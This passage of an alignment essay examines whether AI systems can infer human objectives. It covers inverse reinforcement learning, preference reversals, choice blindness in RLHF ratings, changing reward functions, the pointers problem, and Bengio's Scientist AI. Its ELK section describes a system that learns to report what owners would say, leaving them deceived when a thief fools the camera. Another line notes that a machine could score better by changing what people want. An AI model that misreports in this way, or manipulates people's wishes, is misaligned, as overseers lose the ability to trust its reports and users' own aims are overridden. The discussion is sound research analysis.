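Researchers can learn a great deal if they assume a planner. Rawat and Rust (2026), in *Dynamic Discrete Choice and Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, survey inverse reinforcement learning and its counterpart in economics. The largest published application they know of used 110 million Google Maps trips to estimate how travellers trade off factors such as traffic, distance, hills and scenery, and it improved the quality of recommended routes by 16–24%. Its normative assumption is roughly that drivers mostly choose the routes they like, which few people would object to.

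Even with a known planner, several reward functions can fit the same behaviour. For example, suppose a woman can take the bus to work or walk to the park. Under one reward function, being at work is worth 10 to her, being in the park is worth 6, and the journeys are worth nothing. Under another, riding the bus is worth 10, walking is worth 6, and the destinations are worth nothing. Each option has the same total reward under both functions, so her choices are the same, including how often she picks the worse option if she is a little erratic.

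*A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II* (2026) gives the general theorem for a planner that picks better options more often but not always. Behaviour in a fixed environment determines the reward function only up to a "potential", a number for each state that one can add to the rewards for arriving there and subtract from the rewards for what happens next. In the example, the potential is 10 for work and 6 for the park. *Fast Rates for Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2026) extends the theorem to much more general sets of states and actions, where behaviour also does not determine the rewards for events that have no chance of happening. *Efficient Reward Identification In Max Entropy Reinforcement Learning* (2025) chooses among the remaining candidates by preferring rewards with a simple structure, such as those that are mostly zero. That preference wouldn't help with the bus, since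 each account has two nonzero rewards.

A change in the environment would help tell the two motives apart. If the bus and the footpath swapped destinations, the woman who cares about work would walk and the one who likes buses would ride. Mindermann and Armstrong accept that ambiguities like this one disappear when an observer sees optimal behaviour under every possible set of dynamics, but the ambiguity between planners remains even then.

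What an observer can learn also depends on how much it assumes about the planner. *Learning the Preferences of a Learning Agent* (2026) considers a person who is still learning to act well and assumes only that her average regret shrinks towards zero. In general, her behaviour then reveals only her favourite action in each state, not how she ranks the others. If she is instead "Boltzmann-rational", choosing each option with a probability that rises with its value, the paper can bound the error in the inferred rewards. This stronger assumption is less realistic because it requires her to estimate those values perfectly.

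Assuming a planner can let a researcher separate people's mistakes from their wishes. *Identification of Rational Inattention-Additive Random Utility Models* (2026) models people who find attention costly and decide how much to give before they choose. In the simplest version of the model, their choices reveal part of their utility function and the cost of attention, even if their beliefs are wrong and unknown to the researcher. Without knowing those beliefs, the researcher can recover only some features of the rest of the utility function. If the researcher knew the whole utility function, they could also work out the mistaken beliefs. These results all depend on people allocating attention as the model assumes.

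Biechy, Li and colleagues (2026), in *From Observation to Intervention*, study a case in which the observer isn't sure whether a user is biased. The user repeatedly picks among options and learns from the results, and the observer sees only the picks. Suppose, with invented numbers, that one café serves a good meal on 80% of visits and another on 50%, and that the user remembers good meals as good half the time and bad meals as good 70% of the time. To her the cafés seem good on 54% and 60% of visits, so she drifts towards the worse one. A user with an accurate memory, in a town where the cafés really are good on 54% and 60% of visits, makes the same choices with the same probabilities. Biechy and colleagues prove that the observer's odds between the two users never move. (An observer who could try the food would know which town it was in.)

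They also prove that intervening can help. A user with confirmation bias discounts bad results from an option she already expects to be good. If the observer can force a long enough run of failures on that option, an unbiased user gives it up, while the biased one keeps going back. The same test can fail for a distortion that doesn't depend on what the user expects. Nobody yet knows whether watching alone could reveal confirmation bias. The intervention works because the two users would behave differently in a situation the observer hadn't seen. Mindermann and Armstrong's observer already knows the behaviour in all such situations, so intervening would give it no new information.

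### Where the assumption could come from

Asking her would not settle which account is right. She says she likes tea, but she would say the same on the mirror-image account, because the reversed planner governs everything she does, including what she says. Testimony about ordinary facts can also be false. An owner who says there is a spare copy of his papers in the drawer may be lying, but someone can open the drawer. To check what she says about tea, an observer would have to look inside her head.

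The theorem concerns only behaviour, so it doesn't cover evidence from inside the agent. The appendices to *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* illustrate this with a game of poker. Alice has a full house, which only one unlikely hand could beat, but Bob has been playing as though he holds it. She calls. She could be trying to win money, or she could be attracted to Bob and trying to flatter him by losing. Mindermann and Armstrong write a short program for each motive. The one that wants money estimates Alice's chance of winning from the cards and calls if it is above one half. The other estimates it from Bob's behaviour and calls if it is below one half. Both programs call in this hand, but anyone who reads them can tell which motive each one represents.

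But someone reading the programs relies on variable names such as "chance of winning", and brains have no such labels. In *Figuring out what Alice wants*, Armstrong suggests looking for the partial models people build of their situations and the marks they use in them to rate outcomes as better or worse. A commenter replies that someone must still decide which models and marks are the person's own, since her brain also models her friends, including their likes and dislikes. Armstrong agrees that treating the marks as her preferences is a normative assumption. The assumption is fairly modest, and with it brain data could in principle rule out the mirror image. It helps less with a smoker, who may mark the next cigarette as good and also wish that she didn't.

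Knowing how people evolved narrows the candidate objectives less than one might hope. Natural selection acts on behavior, so a creature that hated food but always did what it hated would have eaten as well as one that liked food. Mindermann and Armstrong also consider treating biases as efficient shortcuts for the conditions in which people evolved. They object that this assumes human goals roughly match what evolution selected for, which they certainly don't.

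Yet people regularly guess each other's wishes, and their guesses largely agree, as the ratings of the aliens in the mazes did. Mindermann and Armstrong conclude that people share assumptions that go beyond simplicity and don't come from observation. A comment on Armstrong's physics post gives the example of a person who drinks coffee every morning but may really want to drink less. By similar reasoning, a person who has never tried heroin may be making a mistake, since after trying it she would behave as if she wanted it. Both explanations can fit the behaviour, but almost everyone takes the first seriously and rejects the second.

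This makes Armstrong fairly optimistic. He calls the problem "impossible in theory, but doable in practice", and proposes to extract the assumptions people already use and give them to the machine. The commenter on *Figuring out what Alice wants* objects that these assumptions are no easier to identify than the wishes themselves, and that a machine that copied them would also copy people's misjudgements of one another. Armstrong agrees that identifying the assumptions is no easier, but doesn't think the problem is insoluble.

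A system trained on human writing may be able to extract some objectives without an added normative assumption, because the assumption is already in the data as a fact about how people talk. People say that someone "wants" tea when she keeps choosing it and seems pleased to get it, so the ordinary meaning of the word excludes the mirror-image hypothesis that she wants to avoid it. Bengio and colleagues similarly expect a hidden statement to get its meaning from all the paraphrases, contradictions, measurements and reported remarks that it has to fit. This appeal to ordinary usage is probably the best answer the first view has, and it works well for tea. But people disagree about whether the smoker really wants the cigarette, and a system could learn from their disagreement only that they disagree.

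A Bayesian could also write the assumption openly into the prior, for instance by giving reversed planners a probability of one in a million. Other people could then at least dispute it. Every Bayesian needs a prior, but priors about ordinary facts matter less and less as evidence comes in, and this one does not. Suppose two people give a hypothesis probabilities of 0.9 and 0.1, and then make ten independent observations, each three times as likely if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. Both end up above 0.999. If they disagree in the same way about whether the woman loves tea or has a reversed planner, they will disagree by exactly as much after ten thousand breakfasts. So the inference claim holds only in a weaker form, as ordinary updating plus an assumption that the updating never tests.

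### What the Scientist AI guarantees about intentions

Bengio and colleagues build part of this limit into their definitions. They call a variable observable if someone might observe it directly or could in principle deduce it from what people observe directly. Intentions and beliefs don't meet this definition. They also require that data reveal more about the right causal theory as they accumulate, but only up to what all the observable variables together would reveal. Even endless data of this kind may not distinguish two theories that agree about everything observable.

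They prove their accuracy guarantee for statements that the data settle. For unobservable statements, they argue informally for a weaker guarantee, which covers only the range in which the posterior lies. The prior and the data determine mathematically whether the posterior for "she wants tea" is between 0.5 and 0.7, even if no one can ever check whether she wants tea. If the predictor's answer is 0.60 and its error is very probably no more than 0.02, the true posterior is very probably between 0.58 and 0.62, and so within that range. More computing power shrinks this margin of error.

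This guarantee is compatible with Mindermann and Armstrong's argument. Given a prior that puts 0.9 on the tea lover and 0.1 on the woman with the reversed planner, a perfect predictor would report 0.9 for the tea lover. Given the opposite prior, it would report 0.1, and it would meet the guarantee both times. Bengio and colleagues suggest a neutral prior based on simplicity, but simplicity does not separate these two women. They can then rely only on what the system learns about the meaning of words, which they list among their assumptions.

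They do explicitly ask people to make one normative judgement, which is to choose the harmful event that the guardrail is meant to prevent. They say that identifying the right event is a very difficult question and leave it unresolved.

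## The view that preferences are constructed and change, so there is no fixed objective to find

Mindermann and Armstrong's puzzle, in which an observer can't tell whether the woman at breakfast loves tea or hates it, assumes that she has some objective to find. On the third view, she may not have one. People often work out what they want only when someone asks, and what they want changes as their lives change. A preference is *constructed* if the person forms it while answering, with no earlier stored value to report. If people construct most of their preferences, or keep changing them, nothing in a person may correspond to the fixed θ of an assistance game.

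### Two questions about the same bets

The best-known evidence comes from a gambling study, Lichtenstein and Slovic's *Reversals of Preference Between Bids and Choices in Gambling Decisions* (1971), which used pairs of bets worth about the same on average. In one pair, the safer bet had a 99% chance of winning $4 and a 1% chance of losing $1, while the long shot had a 33% chance of winning $16 and a 67% chance of losing $2. In the first experiment, 173 students said which bet in each pair they would rather play. About an hour later, they imagined owning each bet and named the lowest price at which they would sell it. A student with a stored value for each bet should ask more for the one they chose.

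The students chose the safer bet about half the time, but 127 of the 173 put a higher price on the long shot in every pair where they had chosen the safer bet. The reverse, choosing the long shot but putting a higher price on the safer bet, was rare, and 144 students never did it. Indifference doesn't explain the pattern. On a scale from 1 (a slight preference) to 4 (a very strong one), students who chose the safer bet rated their preference 3.10 on average when their prices later contradicted the choice and 3.06 when their prices agreed with it.

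Lichtenstein and Slovic suggest that people set a price by starting from the amount they could win and adjusting downwards, usually not far enough, whereas a choice has no such starting point. A second experiment, with 49 pairs of bets, supported this. Students chose the safer bet 73% of the time when the long shot carried the larger possible loss, and 34% of the time when the safer bet did, but the losses made no such difference to their prices. The relative size of the winnings affected their prices but not their choices. When students chose the safer bet, they priced the long shot higher 51% of the time, compared with 83% in the first experiment. The reversal was weaker because they named buying prices, which tend to be lower than selling prices.

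*Response-Induced Reversals of Preference in Gambling* (Lichtenstein and Slovic, 1972) repeated the experiment at the Four Queens casino in Las Vegas, with a professional dealer and a roulette wheel. The 44 players who finished a game staked their own money, and seven of them worked as dealers in the city. A player sold a bet only if a random offer matched or beat his price, so he did best by stating what the bet was worth to him. When the bets had a positive average return, players chose the safer one 229 times, but in 185 of those cases (81%) they put a higher price on the long shot. When they chose the long shot, they priced the safer bet higher only 10% of the time.

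### Why repetition would not recover a fixed value

A defender of a fixed θ might say that each player had one true ranking of the bets and sometimes slipped in reporting it. Let p be the share of pairs in which a player truly ranks the safer bet higher, and r the chance of a slip when choosing. The safer bet then wins a share of the choices equal to

p(1 − r) + (1 − p)r

and the same formula, with a different rate of slips, gives its share of the higher prices. In the casino, the safer bet won 47% of the choices but had the higher price only 14% of the time. If slips are less common than right answers, the prices imply that p is at most 14%, and the choices then imply that r is at least 46%. Players would have been choosing almost by tossing a coin. The students in the earlier experiment can't have been doing that, since their choices followed the sizes of the losses so closely.

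Lichtenstein and Slovic also interviewed a student who had preferred one bet to another three times out of three. He had priced his preferred bet at 400 points each time and the other at 500, 650 and 550. When asked, he said he was satisfied with his bids and choices.

Asking this student the same questions repeatedly would probably make an observer surer both that he picks one bet and that he prices the other higher. If his answers were a true value plus random error, the errors would cancel out and the average would approach the true value. Preference reversals are therefore a bigger problem for a fixed θ than for the idea that people report their wishes imprecisely.

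The defender can still add a separate bias for each way of asking. Let θ be how much more the student values the long shot than the safer bet. Pricing then reveals θ + b₁ and choosing reveals θ + b₂, apart from random error. Enough data would give the difference between the two biases but not θ itself, because adding 1 to θ and subtracting 1 from each bias fits the data equally well. As in the previous section, someone has to assume which way of asking is closer to the truth. Lichtenstein and Slovic wrote in 1972 as if there were a truth, since they thought the strain of combining different kinds of information could make people do an injustice to their underlying values. A supporter of the third view would drop θ and keep only the two ways of answering, which predicts the same behaviour with one variable fewer.

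The experiments don't show that people construct every preference. The two bets in each pair were worth nearly the same, and nobody has found a way of asking that makes people prefer $1 to $4. So people may construct their preferences mostly when a choice is close or unfamiliar.

### Arbitrary numbers and swapped choices

Research on anchoring, like the study with social security numbers in the previous section, also suggests that preferences are constructed. In 2003, Dan Ariely, George Loewenstein and Drazen Prelec reported that arbitrary numbers changed how much money people wanted in return for listening to annoying sounds, which have no market price. *Anchors as Semantic Primes in Value Construction*, a later experiment, found the same with randomly drawn numbers. Its effect was smaller than the one in 2003 but larger than in another team's study. For ordinary goods, *Anchors on prices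 of consumer goods only hold when decisions are hypothetical* reports that the effect did not hold when decisions were real. Anchoring is therefore better evidence about how people value unfamiliar experiences than about what they will actually pay for ordinary goods.

In 2005, Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and their colleagues tested whether people notice when they don't get what they chose. Participants picked which of two faces they found more attractive, then explained their choice. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give them the photograph they had rejected. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* says that participants reported only 13% of the swaps. In most of the other swaps, they seemed to accept the face as their own choice and gave reasons for choosing it.

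Detection rates vary widely between experiments. *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*, a replication in Singapore, found that participants reported 16.9% of 160 swaps immediately, although three quarters of the participants had mentioned some problem by the end. In *Sad Facial Expressions Increase Choice Blindness*, the rate was 34% for neutral faces and 18% for sad ones. It was 40.5% in *Memory impairment is not sufficient for choice blindness to occur*, where the experimenters altered people's ratings of how sympathetic they found someone. Pupil measurements in *Restoring sight in choice blindness* suggest that some people detect a swap without saying so.

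*Aligning to Illusions* (Wu, 2026) applied the method to rating AI answers. Fifty people compared pairs of answers, and four times each they had to justify their choice while looking at the answer they had rejected, labeled as the one they had selected. They detected 9% of the 200 swaps. One participant had picked an answer that traced Lucifer's name "morning star" to the planet Venus, but then defended the rejected answer, which called Lucifer himself a planet, as specific and accurate.

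People might fail to mention a swap because they have forgotten their answer or don't want to make a fuss. Changes in their later choices are better evidence that they construct preferences. Wu cites earlier experiments in which swapped choices of faces carried over into later choices, and reversed answers about politics shifted voting intentions. In those experiments, the reports partly produced the preferences.

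This is relevant to reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common training method in which a program called a reward model learns from people's comparisons how to score answers. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) argues that researchers have put much effort into learning from these comparisons but have rarely asked whether they express preferences. Mistakes in close comparisons also do more damage than other mistakes. When Wu reversed people's verdicts on the 30% of pairs that were hardest to separate, the smaller of two reward models changed its ranking in 40% of pairs. Reversing the easiest 30% changed its ranking in 23%.

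### Values with no common scale

*Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) makes a general case against treating preferences as basic. A preference is only a ranking of one option above another. People form these rankings from reasons and from concepts such as honesty, health or beauty, which both describe and evaluate. A system that learned only the rankings would have little basis for extending them to new options.

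Zhi-Xuan and colleagues propose modelling a decision in three steps: evaluate, commensurate and decide. For example, a woman might have to choose between staying in a democratic country, where she is at severe risk of poverty, and moving to one with material security but no political freedom. She first judges each option separately for freedom and for security. She then tries to weigh those judgements against each other, in a way that depends on her situation. Finally, she acts on whatever ranking results.

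The second step may fail, and she may find neither country better without finding them equally good. One way to check is to offer her another $100 a year to move. If the options had been exactly equal, the extra money should make moving better, so if she still can't say which is better, they weren't equal. A utility function can't represent this, because it gives each option a number, and for any two numbers, either one is larger or they are equal.

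*The Specification Trap* adopts a stronger position from the philosopher Isaiah Berlin, who argued that values such as liberty, equality and mercy often have no common measure. If he is right, the true utility function that the AI in an assistance game tries to estimate does not exist. Uncertainty about θ doesn't cover this possibility, because every θ in Θ stands for a complete reward function. The hypothesis that a person has no such function therefore has a prior probability of zero, and no evidence can raise it.

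This is a limitation of assistance games, not of world models in general. The Scientist AI could consider theories in which a person ranks some options but not others. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues list several ways to represent such theories, including a separate score for each value and a range of scores instead of a single number. The representation claim therefore still holds if a human objective can be more complicated than one reward function. The design claim is weaker, because the two designs would then also differ in what they can be uncertain about.

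It is hard to know how often values really lack a common scale. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite experiments in which people have incomplete preferences. But someone who can't choose between two countries may not have thought about it long enough, and the experiments don't test Berlin's philosophical claim that there is sometimes nothing more to discover. A machine has to act before this question is settled. As *The Specification Trap* points out, a system that keeps freedom and security on separate scales still needs some weighting to pick one plan.

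### Modelling how preferences arise

Defenders of the first view have a good reply to much of this. A world model can represent the process that produces a woman's preferences, rather than a single number for what she wants. Its variables would include her values, history and present situation, and the wording of the question. To predict the gamblers' reversals, it needs little more than a variable for whether they were asked to name a price or make a choice. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues say that a system could in principle run their three steps backwards to infer the values behind a decision, much as Baker and colleagues inverted planning to infer goals. They add that decisions alone may reveal too little, and that language models could supply some of the meaning of words like "helpful".

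Modelling the process can also reveal a fixed objective behind changing behaviour. Chan, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues (2019), in *The Assistive Multi-Armed Bandit*, study a person who is finding out what she likes, for instance by trying different ways of organizing her desk. Her objective θ, the average reward of each option, stays fixed while she learns it by experience. A robot chooses which option she gets, seeing what she asks for but not how much she enjoys the result. If she asks most often for whatever has worked best on average so far, a robot can make sure that she tries everything and eventually gets the best option almost every time. If the robot instead treats her early requests as settled tastes, the pair may get stuck permanently on a worse option.

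People's choices may not show whether they have changed their minds in this way or in another. *Moral Change or Noise?* (2025) tracked laypeople's answers to hypothetical decisions about who should get a kidney, and found that some people's preferences shifted within days. The choices didn't show why, and the paper recommends also asking people for their reasons.

The reply shows that constructed preferences can still be predicted. But suppose a perfect model predicts that the student will choose the safer bet and put a higher price on the long shot, and a helper can get him only one of them. Asking him wouldn't settle which one to get, because his answer would depend on whether he was asked to choose or to name a price, and the model already predicts both answers.

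### Which stage of a life to serve

Preferences that change over years raise the same difficulty on a larger scale. In the cooking example from section 2, the robot's model included a factor that kept the recipe in the human's mind the same from one step to the next. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, drop that assumption. Their model, the dynamic reward Markov decision process, has a transition rule

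T(s′, θ′ | s, θ, a)

which gives the probability that the world moves from state s to s′ and the person from θ to θ′ when the machine takes action a. Here θ covers anything in the person's mind that affects how she evaluates events, such as her beliefs, emotions and preferences. Each θ has its own reward function, so the same event can have several scores. The situation is "normatively ambiguous" if no single policy is best according to every θ that the person could come to have.

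For example, Elena plans to move abroad for work in two years, and an assistant will invest her savings each year for six years. Before the move, she wants a house in her home village. Afterwards, she will want a flat in her new city. Suppose a world model predicts all of this with certainty, and nothing the assistant does will affect it. Suppose also that, before the move, Elena scores a year's savings at 10 if they go towards the house, 0 if they go towards the flat and 5 if they stay in the bank. After the move, she scores the same options at 2, 7 and 5.

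| Plan for the six years | Scored by her first wishes | Scored by her last wishes | Scored by her wishes in each year |
|---|---|---|---|
| House every year | 60 | 12 | 28 |
| Flat every year | 0 | 42 | 28 |
| House for two years, then flat | 20 | 32 | 48 |
| Money stays in the bank | 30 | 30 | 30 |

Each way of scoring favours a different plan. Nothing about Elena is uncertain, so more evidence can't settle which plan the assistant should choose. Carroll and colleagues make the same point about their own analysis, which assumes that the machine has complete information about the reward functions and how they change. In practice it would have to learn these, but the difficulty remains even with complete information.

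Carroll and colleagues compare eight standards, including the three in the table's scoring columns, which they call initial, final and real-time reward. Three others agree with real-time reward in Elena's case, because the assistant has no effect on her wishes. Another treats a single θ as correct, which might be what she would want after ideal reflection. The last allows a plan only if every θ rates it at least as highly as doing nothing. Under that standard, Elena's assistant would leave the money in the bank, since any other plan is worse by either her first or her last wishes. Carroll and colleagues suggest that existing systems already use such standards implicitly. Recommender systems that count clicks are closest to real-time reward, while training a language model on people's verdicts about finished answers is closest to final reward.

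None of the standards is right in every case. Carroll and colleagues adapt an example from the philosopher Derek Parfit, in which a man's greatest ambition is to be a poet, but he would hate the life once he had it. A machine that served his initial wishes would push him into poetry and keep him there. (Under some standards, a machine could also score better by changing what people want.)

Carroll and colleagues argue that the problem remains even if a modeller makes Elena's wishes part of the state, so that one reward function covers all six years, because that function must still specify which wishes count when. If it scores each year by that year's wishes, the modeller has chosen the last column of the table, perhaps without noticing. They also prove that, for any standard, an ordinary decision problem with a single reward function has the same best policies, as long as its state includes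 the whole history. The mathematics can therefore express every column, and it gives no grounds for choosing among them.

Two more of their examples show this. Bob doesn't want to see conspiracy theories, but he would want them if the system showed him some. Diana, tired and on the sofa, doesn't want her AI trainer to nudge her into exercising, but she would be glad of the nudges once she had started. The two cases have the same states, actions, transitions and rewards, so a rule based only on these must treat them alike. Yet many people would side with Bob before he sees the conspiracy theories and with Diana after she has exercised. A fuller world model would include facts that distinguish the cases, such as that the conspiracy theories are false. But someone would still have to decide that a wish counts for less if it is based on a false belief.

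Perhaps Elena could say which of her wishes should count. Suppose she says before leaving that the assistant should always follow her latest instructions, and she still thinks so six years later. Then she accepts the same standard throughout, and ordinary evidence can reveal it. Many real changes of mind are probably like this, and the third view's problem doesn't arise in them.

Sometimes, though, people also disagree with their earlier selves about the rule. In another of Carroll and colleagues' examples, Alice asks her assistant to help her eat healthily and to refuse any future request for unhealthy food. Later, she tells it to forget that and order her fast food. She now disagrees with her earlier self about which instruction the assistant should follow. *The Specification Trap* argues more generally that preferences about how to resolve conflicts between values are themselves values,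 so they can conflict too.

Carroll and colleagues are still cautiously optimistic, because people manage to help friends whose wishes change without a theory of whose wishes count. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues suggest that a general-purpose assistant should aim to be a good assistant instead of trying to satisfy a person's preferences. It would allow her values to change, avoid manipulating her, and not pretend to know which option is best when she can't compare them. That might mean telling Elena what each plan would rule out later and keeping the money available until she has lived abroad for a while. But this standard comes from a view about how helpers ought to behave, which data about Elena can't establish. A Scientist AI could report every number in the table, but whoever invested her savings based on that report would still have to choose which column to use.

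## Whether the model's variables mean what people value

The numbers in Elena's table depend on her and her assistant meaning the same thing by "a house in her home village". That is a safe assumption for a house, but less safe for many other things people care about, such as whether a friend is happy, because a machine with a much better theory of the world may not use the same concepts as she does. A machine can forecast what Elena will do if it has variables that predict her behaviour, but to help her it also needs variables that stand for the things she wants. The representation claim is much less useful if an accurate model might not contain those variables.

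### Values as functions of a person's own model

The alignment researcher John Wentworth calls this the pointers problem. In *The Pointers Problem* (2020), he sets human biases aside by treating a person as an ideal Bayesian agent. She has a model of the world with variables X, and she picks the action with the highest expected value of u(X), where u is her utility function. She doesn't observe most of these variables. She infers trees, cars and other people from the light that reaches her eyes, and her utility function takes those inferred things as inputs.

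She also cares about how they really are. She wants her friend to be happy, not miserable behind a convincing smile. She may hope that someone who went missing ten years ago is living a good life, though she will never find out. So u depends on things she will never know, even though her choices depend only on her estimates of them.

Wentworth gives an example of a machine that learns a person's estimates instead of her values. It shows her pictures of possible worlds and asks her to rank the worlds. In some of them, a genocide is taking place in an obscure country. She ranks such a world low if its pictures happen to include a news photograph of mass graves, but otherwise she doesn't notice the genocide. The machine concludes that she prefers genocides that stay out of the news. It has learned E[u(X) | pictures], her estimate of the value based on the pictures, instead of u(X), the value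 itself.

The machine could describe its possible actions and ask a person to rank them, but this helps only if she can foresee their effects. A premodern farmer could not have ranked plans that involved genetic engineering. The machine could also watch what she chooses, but even if she never makes a mistake, it can't learn from her choices how much she values the happiness of people she can't affect.

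Assistance games avoid the problem by assumption. Both players see the same world states, and θ only settles how the reward function scores them. In the cooking example, the human and the robot both count pieces of bread. Without a shared set of states, the robot needs a translation. Let S_H be the states in the human's model and S_M the states in the machine's. Her utility function U_H scores members of S_H, but the machine's predictions are about members of S_M. To apply her utility function to its own predictions, the machine needs a rule φ that turns each state in S_M into one in S_H:

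U_M(s) = U_H(φ(s))

φ should be fairly easy to find for trees. Wentworth observes that even an alien with a very different model of the Earth could recognize that examining one tree gives information about others, so the alien would have a use for the concept of a tree. Some other human concepts don't correspond to any pattern like this.

### An offering to a ghost

Wentworth's example is a person who values the happiness of ghosts. To illustrate it with invented details and numbers, suppose a man leaves food on his grandmother's grave every year so that her ghost will be content. In his model, the ghost is content with probability 0.9 if he leaves food and 0.2 if he doesn't. Her contentment is worth 10 to him and the food costs him 1. Leaving food is worth 0.9 × 10 − 1 = 8 and leaving none is worth 0.2 × 10 = 2, so he leaves food every year.

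The machine's model is better than the man's and contains no ghosts. It includes the food, the foxes that eat it, and the man's beliefs, and it predicts his visits perfectly. Suppose the machine also knows his planner and utility function exactly, so it doesn't have to work out which of several objectives explains his behaviour. One year he is ill and asks the machine to keep his grandmother content. In the table, each option scores 10 if the condition on the left holds, and loses 1 if the machine buys food.

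| Translation of "she is content" | Leave food and tell him | Leave none but claim to have left some | Leave none and tell him |
|---|---|---|---|
| He believes she is content | 9 | 10 | 0 |
| There is food on the grave | 9 | 0 | 0 |
| Nothing in the world | −1 | 0 | 0 |

The best option is a lie under the first translation, a trip to the cemetery under the second, and saving the money under the third. The man would reject the first, since he wants his grandmother to be content, not just to believe that she is. But his past behaviour can't show which translation is right, because his own model explains everything he has done and all three translations are compatible with it. The machine could ask what he would want if he stopped believing in ghosts. He might want the family to remember her, but that would be an idealized preference.

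Wentworth presents this as a dilemma. If the machine plans with the man's model, its predictions may be wrong, and if it plans with a better one, the things he values may be undefined. A defender of the reduction can soften the dilemma by pointing out that the man is part of the world, so a thorough world model includes his model as well as its own account of the cemetery. The machine can then use its own account to predict what will happen and his model to work out what he meant.

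This reply seems right, but it preserves only a weak form of the representation claim. "He wants his grandmother's ghost to be content" is a true statement about him, and a modeller can give it a variable, but there is no such variable for the state of affairs that would satisfy the wish. A forecaster needs to represent only the wish, while a helper also needs φ, which successful prediction doesn't test.

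Ghosts are an extreme case, and more often a concept probably splits into several. A better psychology might replace "happy" with separate quantities for mood, pleasure and satisfaction with life. These may ordinarily rise and fall together, but a new drug could raise one and lower another. Someone who wants her friend to be happy may never have considered which of them she means.

### What is so and what a person would say

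Even if the machine's model contains the right variable, people still have to find out its value. Bengio explains in *Disentangling Agency & Predictive Power Without Solving ELK* that designers normally make it possible to query a variable by training the model on examples of it, but they may have no examples of a hidden one. Paul Christiano, Ajeya Cotra and Mark Xu described this in 2021 as the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK). In their best-known example, an AI system guards a diamond in a vault, and the owners watch the vault through a camera.

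Suppose the owners train the system to answer "Is the diamond there?" using cases where they are confident of the answer. The system might learn a truthful rule of reporting whether the diamond is there according to its own model, or an imitative rule of reporting what an owner looking at the camera would say. Both rules give the same answers wherever the owners are right. If a thief takes the diamond and puts a photograph of it in front of the lens, the imitative rule still gives the answer "yes".

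Mistakes in the training data favour the imitative rule. Suppose the owners answered 1,000 times and were wrong 10 times, always because the lens had fogged up. The imitative rule predicts all 1,000 answers. Under the truthful rule, the 10 mistakes are random slips with a probability of 1% each, which makes the full set of answers about 2⁸¹ times less likely than under the imitative rule. With a prior that halves for every extra bit of description, the imitative rule could be 80 bits longer and still be more probable. More data of the same kind would increase the difference.

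Human objectives raise the same difficulty. A model could use a variable for what is good for Elena or one for what she would say is good for her, and her answers to questions depend directly on the second. Ordinary updating may therefore settle on the wrong variable, which weakens the claim that a model can infer human objectives as it infers other hidden variables.

### Recording who said what

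Bengio and colleagues respond to this problem by recording a remark as something that someone said rather than as a fact, as with the Flat Earth web page. They reserve a separate, factual form for direct measurements, the results of computations that someone has run, and proven statements. By default, they treat even the claims in scientific papers as things that someone said.

When the data record someone making a claim, a companion model called the Explainer must propose the claim's truth as a hidden variable that might explain why the person said it. It can also propose others, such as the speaker's intentions. The predictor then has to assign the claim a probability, so its training includes factual statements even in fields where nearly all the data are things people have said. People later phrase their questions to the predictor as factual statements of the same kind. The podcast host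 Robert Wiblin, summarizing an April 2026 interview with Bengio, contrasts this with current language models, which may represent the truth internally but answer as some persona would.

In the vault example, the data would now contain records such as "The owner said at nine that the diamond was there", which is true even if the lens was fogged and the diamond was gone. The 10 mistakes therefore no longer count against a variable for whether the diamond is there. Combined with an account of how fog misleads the owners, that variable can predict all 1,000 remarks as well as the imitative rule does, so the 81-bit penalty disappears. It can also explain observations that the imitative rule can't, such as the reading on a scale under the diamond or a dealer's offer of a very similar stone.

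This is an instance of Bengio and colleagues' general argument that one hidden fact can explain many scattered remarks. They add that facts usually cause remarks rather than the reverse, and that facts constrain one another more than remarks do, since two people can contradict each other and the record of what each said will still be true. Researchers could test whether a trained system has learned the intended meanings by checking whether its answers stay consistent across paraphrases, translations and contradictions. They could also compare its answers about whether a claim is true with its answers about whether someone would make it.

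When someone at the talk asked which part of the programme might be hardest, Bengio mentioned the risk that the meaning of the hidden variables could drift. He has arguments that it shouldn't, but he can't completely rule it out.

The approach is probably most reliable for facts like the diamond's location, which leave many traces besides what people say. It is less reliable when everyone who reports on something depends on the same misleading signs, because a variable for what people would say then explains almost as much of the data as a variable for the truth.

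Writing everything in natural language also helps with the pointers problem, since it ties the machine's variables to human concepts. But natural language can also describe things that don't exist, as in "his grandmother's ghost is content". A predictor would presumably give that sentence a probability near zero, which is correct but doesn't help anyone work out what to do for the man who wants it to be true.

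A better theory may also contain concepts that people have no words for. For this reason, Bengio and colleagues admit that the problem of eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is not fully resolved. Internal representations could contain beliefs that no statement from the Explainer expresses. A predictor might also compute something that its answers don't reflect. Their definition of caution allows this, because it rules out only confidence that the true posterior doesn't support.

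Bengio describes the result as an asymmetry. With enough data and computing power, people could trust the system's confident answers, but it might answer "unknown" even when it has in effect worked out the answer. He considers this sufficient for safety, since a guardrail can block any action that the system is uncertain about. It is less satisfactory for a machine meant to help people get what they want, because the machine might not tell them a fact they need.

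### Moral claims and the word "harmful"

The claim that the diamond is in the vault is either true or false. Philosophers disagree about whether moral claims are true or false in the same way, and some hold that "torture is wrong" expresses an attitude rather than a fact. Bengio and colleagues try to avoid taking a side by recording only who said that torture is wrong, and they limit their accuracy guarantee to claims with determinate truth values.

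Recording the remark is neutral, but the Explainer must also add a truth variable for every asserted claim, so someone has to decide whether "torture is wrong" is a claim in this sense. If it is, the system will assign it a probability, as it would for a claim about chemistry. If it is a disguised preference, like "Red is the best color", it gets no truth variable, and the system models only the speaker's attitude. Choosing either treatment for a moral sentence means taking a position in the dispute that the format was meant to avoid. Bengio and colleagues specify what converting the data must achieve, but don't give an algorithm for it.

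The guardrail has to estimate the probability of harm, and "harm" is a word of this kind. Suppose a doctor gives a dying patient a painkiller that spares her a week of severe pain but shortens her life by a week.

| Statement | Is it definitely true or false? | Does it settle what the guardrail should do? |
|---|---|---|
| She died at least five days sooner than she would have without the drug | Yes | Only if someone has decided that this counts as harm |
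| Her brother said that the drug harmed her | Yes | No, he may be wrong |
| Most people in her country would say that the drug harmed her | Yes, more or less | Only if the majority's opinion should decide |
| The drug harmed her | Disputed | It would go a long way |

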